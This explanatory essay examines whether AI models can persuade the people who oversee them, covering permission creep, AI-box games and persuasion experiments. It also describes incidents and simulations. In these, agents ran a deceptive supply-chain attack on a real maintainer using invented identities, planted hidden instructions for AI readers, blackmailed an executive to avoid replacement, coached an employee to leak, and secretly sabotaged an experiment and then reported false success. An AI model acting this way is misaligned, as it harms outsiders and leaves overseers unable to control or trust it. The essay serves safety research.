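In June, the company wants the assistant to reconcile its accounts overnight. The assistant's login expires when the clerks go home, so a systems administrator gives it a standing credential, which stays valid until somebody revokes it. The quickest credential to arrange belongs to an existing service account, which can also release payments of up to £5,000.

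The assistant can now read an email from a stranger, change a supplier's bank details and send money to the new account. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails a new account number. In January, the assistant might have repeated the false number to a clerk. In March, it might have entered the number in the records, where a clerk could still notice it before paying. After June, it could send the money overnight, before a clerk had a chance to notice.

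In January, the manager would have refused to let the assistant pay new accounts overnight with nobody watching. But the assistant didn't need to persuade the manager or the administrator, because at each step the person approving compared the new access with what the assistant already had, and the difference was small. The manager may not have known what the service account could do, and the administrator may not have known that the assistant could edit bank details.

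Security agencies recognise this kind of risk. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). According to TechNation, the risks covered in the guidance include "privilege creep", the slow build-up of permissions beyond what a job requires.

Usage data from Claude Code fits the pattern. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40 percent. Some of this increase may be selection, since people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions. But settings files also show widespread and growing use of automatic approval. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point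 a week. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. These users are mostly programmers working with one company's product, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, such as in an accounts department.

Growing access isn't always a sign of carelessness. The same experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but it requires someone to be watching, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler at three in the morning.

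A less comfortable explanation is that people relax because nothing has gone wrong yet. Simon Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to AI. An organisation that ignores a safety rule and gets away with it starts to treat the lower standard as normal. People have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In the example, three months of read access without incident would make write access look safe, although they are no evidence of what the assistant will do when it can change the records.

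One remedy is to review a model whenever its access changes. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineer Daniel Alabi argues that OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of its test. Alabi thinks that whenever a model gains a new capability partway through a task, people should reassess its abilities and tools and decide whether to let it continue. For the wholesaler, this would mean asking in June what the assistant could do with the new credential combined with everything it already had. These reviews take time, and if a company held one for every trivial change, its staff would soon approve them without reading them.

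### The case against the scenario

People who picture a dramatic conversation with a boxed AI may watch the wrong thing. At the wholesaler, they would study the assistant's messages for signs of manipulation while the administrator gave it the ability to send money. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of a companion to Yudkowsky's own book, answers "They won't" and calls the idea that companies might box advanced AI "rather quaint" now that they connect their models to the internet and to people's email. That answer has become less accurate since October 2026, when OpenAI moved its frontier training offline, building something like a box once its models had given it a strong enough reason.

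The page's more general argument is that a box is either useless or unsafe, because any channel that lets an AI do good also lets it do harm. This seems right about Alice but too strong as a general rule. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a simple program checks every step, people can use the result without trusting the model or following its instructions. Many tasks fall between writing a checkable proof and building a machine nobody understands, and an operator can choose which of them to give the model.

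A real system may also not need to persuade anyone. OpenAI's agents got out through software flaws, without persuading a member of staff to let them onto the internet. The games also left out escape by trickery, since a gatekeeper who accepted a dangerous blueprint had not officially lost. Yudkowsky did propose a variant in which the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third party as judge. That variant would have better represented an engineer installing code that an AI wrote.

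The scenario may even have discouraged people from using boxes. Anyone who concluded from the games that boxing was hopeless had little reason to press companies to try it, though nobody can say whether such pressure would have worked. The games did not show that boxing was hopeless, because Yudkowsky's claim was about minds far beyond human ability, and a box might hold a weaker system or at least slow it down.

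### What survives, and where it applies

The boxed-AI scenario began as a reply to people who said they could always refuse to let an AI out, and it was meant to show that human refusal is a weak barrier. Much of the criticism treats it as a forecast of how companies would behave, but its point doesn't depend on anyone keeping an AI in a box. If a determined arguer can sometimes talk a forewarned volunteer out of a firm decision, an employee who has a deadline and isn't expecting to be persuaded is unlikely to resist better. The games had low stakes, though, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to real deployment.

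The human decision also matters more as isolation improves. Suppose that over a year an isolated model has a 9 percent chance of getting out through a technical flaw and a 1 percent chance because a person lets it out. People then account for about a tenth of the risk. If engineers cut the technical risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls from roughly 10 percent to 1.1 percent, but people account for about nine-tenths of what remains. Their share could be higher still if a model that finds no flaw in the software tries to persuade the staff instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether OpenAI's model would have manipulated Hugging Face's employees if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. The incident doesn't show whether it would have, because the agents found technical routes that worked.

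Researchers can't remove people from the setup either. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* sketches a plan that begins by training an AI agent in a secure box until it is highly capable. People then have to study the agent and decide what to do with it, and it might influence any of them who read its output.

The scenario therefore fits decisions in which an identifiable person can say no, a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and the model can affect what that person believes. Examples include connecting an isolated test environment to the live internet, letting a model's weights leave a secure system, and giving an agent administrator rights over a company's network. A smaller version already occurs in OpenAI's internal work, where a monitor can pause a long-running session and the user decides whether the alarm was false. A user who relies on the model's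 own account of what it was doing is in much the same position as the scenario's gatekeeper.

The scenario fits poorly where a default setting or a series of minor permissions has already given the model access. An organisation can prevent this by choosing a threshold in advance, such as the point at which an agent could move money without a person's involvement, and requiring a named member of staff to approve anything that would cross it. At the wholesaler, the request for a standing credential would then have gone to the finance manager as a question about whether to allow unsupervised payments.

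## How persuasive are current models?

An organisation that sends risky requests to a named person is relying on that person to refuse when they should. The AI-box games suggested that a determined arguer can sometimes win such a person over, but they can't show how often that happens or how well a machine would do. Researchers have since run much larger experiments with AI persuaders and found that current models are better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in short text conversations. Most participants were members of the public with little at stake, so the results don't carry over directly to an operator.

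### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to talk with an AI that tries to persuade them or, in the control group, to chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the conversation.

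Experiments report the difference between people who talked to the persuader and a control group in percentage points. If average agreement rises from 40 to 55 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 13 points. This doesn't mean that 13 percent of people changed sides. People can also state an opinion without acting on it, so some experiments count actions, such as signing a petition or donating money. Others add a group who talk to a human persuader, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI is unusually persuasive or whether any conversation would have worked.

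These trials are slower and more expensive than having software grade a model's arguments. Gausen (2025), an AISI researcher, defends them in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, arguing that an automated test can spot persuasive arguments in a model's answers, but their effect depends on who the reader is and what they already believed.

### Models against expert humans

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of them from AISI, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based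 dialogue*.

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with either a frontier model or a human, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

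| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
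| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved people by about 13 points. (The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, so it doesn't quite match the others.) In the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the human groups. This comparison is the closest to a gatekeeper's situation, because a gatekeeper also starts out opposed.

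Schoenegger and others (2025) had already found, in *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, that a language model was more persuasive than online workers with a cash incentive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary workers on the same terms, and their results suggest that the model's advantage in the earlier study was not due only to weak opponents.

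Models can also get people to act. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study of 14,779 UK adults in which a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21 to about 40 percent. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) objects that people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is involved. This seems right, especially for a decision about releasing a model.

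### What makes a model persuasive

A study by AISI, the Oxford Internet Institute and others, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes models persuasive. It covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to AISI, and about 91,000 dialogues, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, summarises the findings in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Models shifted people's views by around 10 points on average, and a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Larger models were more persuasive, but additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more. Instructing the model to fill its answers with facts also helped. The methods that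 made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. This weakens the hope that an AI in the strict box would be at a serious disadvantage because it has no information about its gatekeeper. But a demographic profile contains much less than a housemate would know, so the finding doesn't rule out an advantage from knowing someone well.

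Hackenburg and colleagues found further evidence that volume matters. Their models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Tuxedage also relied on speed when he beat SoundLogic. An operator might be able to use a limited channel, with slower and shorter messages, as a safeguard.

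Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This result gives operators little reason to expect that they would notice a model misleading them.

### Steering people towards worse choices

A person who changes their mind on a policy question hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Other experiments have the AI argue for an option that is worse for the person it advises, which is closer to what an operator has to worry about.

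Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Its 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. One version of the AI was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The two versions with the hidden instruction raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still found these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 percent said so, compared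 with 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser.

Such a result might only show that people can't easily compare fitness trackers. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) removed much of that ambiguity by offering participants two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively.

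Google DeepMind ran a much larger study of manipulation, with nine experiments on public policy, finance and health and 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepMind Proved AI Can Manipulate You. Now What?* (2026). The results varied a lot between settings. GReverse's *How Google DeepMind Measured AI Manipulation Effectiveness Across 10,000 Human Participants* (2026) reports that the models had less success with decisions about health than about money. This variation is a reason to be careful about applying any of these numbers to approval requests, which none of the experiments covered. SuanNi's *Can AI Subtly Manipulate Your Decisions?* adds that models which used manipulation more often did not necessarily succeed more often. Counting suspicious messages in a log may therefore be a poor way to estimate a model's influence.

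### Experts who rely on an agent

In the experiment closest to an operator's position, professionals worked with an agent and had to make the final decision themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, gave a realistic task to 50 analysts who practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with whether one thing caused another. They used Claude Code for about an hour to work out whether an advisory programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then had to recommend expanding or ending it.

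*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four analytical decisions that the job required before the recommendation. For example, analysts had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to assess all the farms or only those that had enrolled. Both options were defensible in each decision. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions required it to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

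The analysts chose the option the agent favoured in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50. That means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Some of this may have been reasonable, since an analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses little by taking a suggestion, as they might from a colleague. But that can't be the whole explanation, because analysts who had already chosen an option were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

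The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations. This had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which could be due to chance in a study of this size. Its influence on the earlier decisions seems to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned by coin flip for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

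This may be the most worrying result in the study for an operator. An operator who is wary of a model's request for more access will probably examine the request itself. But they may have already let the model choose the tests meant to show whether the access is safe, or decide which past incidents to count, so that the evidence favours the request before it arrives.

The analysts mostly didn't report this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their decisions, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along with the agent. Either way, an organisation that asks its staff how much they relied on a model may get sincere answers that are badly wrong.

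The analysts still had good reason to use the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The analyses done without AI also took longer, typically 90 minutes rather than 65. People defer to these tools partly because the tools are good, and an operator who forbids them will usually get worse work.

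The study had only 50 people, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as 72 points. The small sample is a more serious problem for the finding that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people deferred. With so few participants, expertise could help a fair amount without the study detecting it.

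### Distortion in ordinary conversations

In nearly all of these experiments, someone had instructed the AI to take a side. Anthropic has also looked for harmful influence in ordinary use, analysing about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of the rest for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The potential was severe for beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

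These rates measure risk, because Anthropic could rarely tell what users did afterwards. The company also found little sign that Claude was steering users. Typically, a user asked Claude to judge a speculative theory or a draft of a grievance, and Claude agreed too readily. Users rated these conversations above average at the time, much as participants in the *PNAS* experiment liked their misleading advisers.

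The low rates are reassuring for the public, but they don't help much in estimating an operator's risk. The filter removed the conversations that most resemble an operator's work, and the ratings weren't designed to catch an engineer who accepts a false claim about a sandbox. The pattern of agreement does carry over to operators. An engineer who is already inclined to loosen a restriction and asks the model whether that would be safe might get the same easy confirmation, even if the model has no plan to gain access.

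### Would an operator be harder to persuade?

None of these studies tested trained operators on requests that would be dangerous to approve. For now, the best approach is to consider how operators differ from the participants and whether each difference would make them easier or harder to persuade.

Several writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to the real world. Simon says that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no evidence of a large effect outside studies. Linch gives such real-world impressions more weight than the experiments, and ranks current models between an average person and an average professional persuader.

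This argument is fairly convincing for elections but weaker for operators, because a model they work with every day already has their attention. Experiments may also understate what a model could do, since researchers have ethical limits. Linch cites a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich let a model argue with Reddit users. The model invented identities, including that of a rape victim, and changed minds more often than about 98 percent of human users. In OpenAI's tests, where contractors rated written arguments, the same model had reached about the 78th percentile.

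The stakes are probably the more important difference. Suppose an engineer rates their willingness to approve a request from 0 to 100 and says yes above 50. A shift of 13 points moves someone from 10 to 23, which is still a refusal, but moves someone else from 40 to 53, which is an approval. In this simple model, a shift of that size matters mainly for requests the engineer is already close to granting. Almost any engineer should still refuse a plain request to release a model, but some may agree to slightly wider permissions under a deadline.

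Even so, a small chance of a wrong approval may be too large if the damage would be severe. In the petition study, the odds of signing rose by a factor of about 2.5. If a conversation raised the odds of a wrong approval by the same factor, a 1 percent chance would become about 2.5 percent. With the factor of five to eight from the *PNAS* experiment, it would become 5 to 7.5 percent. Nobody has shown that these factors apply to approval requests. They could be much smaller for an operator, who may have to explain the decision to an inquiry and so has more reason to be careful than an online participant.

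Expertise seems to help people resist persuasion somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they got less done. A company that measures its engineers by how much they finish therefore discourages the checking that protects it from an agent's mistakes.

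It is less clear that knowing about the danger helps. The investors in the fund experiment followed the chatbot's advice even though they knew its provider had an interest in their choice. But disclosing an interest is a milder warning than a briefing on how a model might try to manipulate you, and researchers have tested stronger countermeasures.

Operators are also exposed for much longer than study participants. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline is less reassuring for operators, who often make a decision during the conversation and talk to the model again the next day. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

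Long use can also change how people relate to an AI. According to Gausen's summary of AISI's research on AI companions, people came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. Anthropic found that the potential for distortion was more severe in conversations where users were more attached to Claude or more dependent on it. These users mostly wanted help with personal matters. An engineer's dependence on a coding agent is different, but it may be at least as strong if the engineer can no longer meet a deadline without the agent.

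Finally, operators may be unable to check what a model tells them. A participant in a policy experiment could in principle have looked up most of the AI's claims. But if an engineer's agent has written 10,000 lines of code overnight and now reports that the remaining errors come from a missing permission, the engineer might need days to find out whether that is true. Training and experience help little here, because the engineer can apply them only to claims they have the time and means to test.

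## Have models tried to persuade the people who could stop them?

In most persuasion experiments, a researcher tells the model which side to take. An operator also has to worry about a model that tries, unprompted, to persuade someone who is blocking it. Agents did this to real people at least twice in 2026, and both times the person refused. Those people were outsiders who could reject an agent's code but not shut the agent down. Nearly all the evidence about models trying to persuade their own operators comes from simulations.

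### The AISI incident of July 2026

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find hidden data. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

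AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events.

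That agent had settled on a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target will later install. It researched a public project's maintainers, proposed a change containing malicious code, and invented several online identities to press a maintainer to approve it. Another GitHub user flagged the code as malicious. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent denied any wrongdoing, publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, and quietly added a new version of the malicious code. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

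The maintainer refused. The agent had also sent messages and files to other people and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its work. One member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI attached several caveats to these findings. The agents had internet access and their hacking filters were turned off, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the limits of the exercise. A task that seems impossible may well push a model towards breaking rules, but some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

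Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought the coverage obscured the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That describes the break-in attempts fairly, but it fits the invented identities less well, because AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network and the agent chose to deceive a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that similar behaviour keeps appearing at several developers, which all stand to lose a lot of money from it.

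AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In July, some of that vigilance came from people who didn't know a test was going on. AISI has since restricted internet access and begun to monitor its tests live.

### What the agent believed

A model that believes everyone it meets is a character in an exercise might lie to them without meaning harm. This reading has some support. In its written reasoning, the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI said in August that it could not be certain what the agent had believed.

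*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that AISI researchers ran in October. A long-running agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, with software simulating the internet. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm anyone.

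After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do real harm, although for some the gap between answer and behavior depended on how the researchers worded the question.

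Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's current approach is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted by the testers, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue the task. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

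An operator can't rely on asking an agent whether its plan would hurt anyone, because Mythos 5 would often have given the right answer and then carried out the plan anyway. Reading the agent's reasoning has limits too. Depending on the model, models wrote anything about possible harm in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. When Mythos 5 did consider harm, its bad arguments could also reassure a monitor. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in an earlier incident.

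The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges to see whether the July incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 percent or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low figures are hard to interpret. Newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so its low figure may not hold if those obstacles shrink. Astra's high figure may be too high, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

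### A campaign that worked

People had already shown that this kind of pressure can succeed. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following spring, accounts under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that the project was moving slowly and urged Collin to hand it to someone with more time. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan increasing responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

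In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ containing a hidden back door, which could have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. He published his findings on 29 March, before the bad versions had reached most of the systems that people rely on. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or proved that the complainers were accomplices, though investigators widely suspect they were.

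Both campaigns apparently used invented people to make one maintainer feel outnumbered. But the agent in AISI's test was a newcomer asking for approval of a malicious change, so a careful reader could find the fault in the request. The complainers in the XZ case asked for help for Collin, who was overworked, and that sounded kind. Checking who they were might have exposed them, but Collin would still have been tired. Jia Tan had done more than two years of good work, and by the time the malicious code appeared, nobody had to persuade Collin to accept it.

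The maintainer's refusal in July is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to a slower attempt. No agent is known to have pursued a deception for two years, and doing so would take a consistency of purpose that few tasks require. But current agents can easily write sound patches and keep up a few online personas, and one agent could try to win the trust of many maintainers at once. A coding agent inside a company would build a track record just by doing its job.

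Pressure can also be open. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent whose code was rejected by a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind, but he didn't. This happened on the public internet with no testers involved, so AISI's remark that it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing holds for the secret campaign but not for pressure in general.

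### Simulated blackmail

Researchers have mostly used fictional companies to test what a model might do to its own operator. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that reads a company's email and can send messages without approval. In the best-known version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction and that Kyle, an executive who was having an affair, would replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shared the new goals.

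Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Other models tried it much less often, including GPT-4o at 15 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick did it only after Anthropic added to the prompt. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. Anthropic saw no harmful behaviour when both were absent. Models often went ahead even when directly ordered not to.

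Anthropic's account of how it designed the emails largely supports the obvious criticism that the scenario was contrived. The emails implied that employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Anthropic closed off these routes deliberately so that all the misbehaviour would take one form that it could count. It acknowledged that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had any. The combination of a shutdown, an affair and no other way out also gives the model a strong hint that the story is supposed to lead to blackmail.

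So we can infer very little from the 96 percent figure about how often a model would blackmail anyone at a real company. It does show that safety training had not ruled the behaviour out. When Anthropic told Claude to decide first whether the situation was a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real, which is some evidence against the suggestion that models were only playing along with a story. No actual executive received a threat, so the experiment can't show whether the blackmail attempts would have worked.

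Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though part of that progress may come from models recognising a famous scenario. When its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, the blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. That rate would be alarming in a real office, but it is far below Opus 4's rate a year earlier.

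### Coaching an employee to disclose

The follow-up by Lynch and colleagues has a subtler case, closer to how an agent might influence somebody at work. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. The company was about to announce that a new model could withstand a certain attack on its safeguards when the attacker put 150 examples in the prompt. Atlas found an older result in which the same model had failed at 15 examples.

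Atlas first did what most people would want. It confronted the head of evaluations, refused to help hide the older results, and reported the matter to the team lead and then to the company's leadership. Leadership replied that it had seen the files and was confident in the result, and Atlas accepted that the decision was theirs. Then the company released the model, the head of evaluations resigned, and the folder disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. It could read a channel the company shared with other AI developers, but AI assistants could not post there.

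In its private reasoning, Atlas considered which colleagues might help and described a junior researcher called Jenny as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her a link to the evidence, told her that researchers elsewhere were praising the false claim, and warned that the files might soon be gone. It listed the remaining ways to get the information out, two of which needed a human to send it. Atlas also told Jenny that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower and that she could lose her job. When she decided to act and asked for help with the wording, it drafted a post that looked like an ordinary question about methods, and she posted it.

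Hardly any message in this exchange would look manipulative to a reviewer on its own. Much of what Atlas told Jenny was accurate within the story, and its concern was legitimate. Some readers will think Atlas did the right thing. For the operator, though, the technical controls worked as intended, and the model still got its message out by equipping a person the controls didn't cover.

The scenario has the same weakness as the blackmail tests, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and revised their scenarios along the way. To avoid planting the idea, they instructed the AI that played the human characters never to hint at outside disclosure. That AI also played Jenny, so her consent is not evidence of what a frightened employee would do. They could not count how often models coached someone, because they had no reliable way to score it automatically. They did find that a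 model itself sent confidential material outside without permission in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models.

In another of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, deceived the project lead, Maya. After she overruled its objection to an experiment on another model, it secretly altered a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though several openly blocked the experiment.

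Maya got the truth by asking precise questions, such as whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left out any local changes. In a different run, Gemini was found out and planned to confess and "appeal to her morality", hoping that a big investigation would stall the experiment. A confession like this may make an operator less careful while the model is still trying to influence them.

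### Taking a model's side

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) that a company's safety case for internal deployment should explicitly address the possibility that a model manipulates staff into widening its access or copying out its weights. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. They add that a model could turn employees into sincere, passionate advocates by convincing them that it deserved moral consideration and that its restrictions were incompatible with this.

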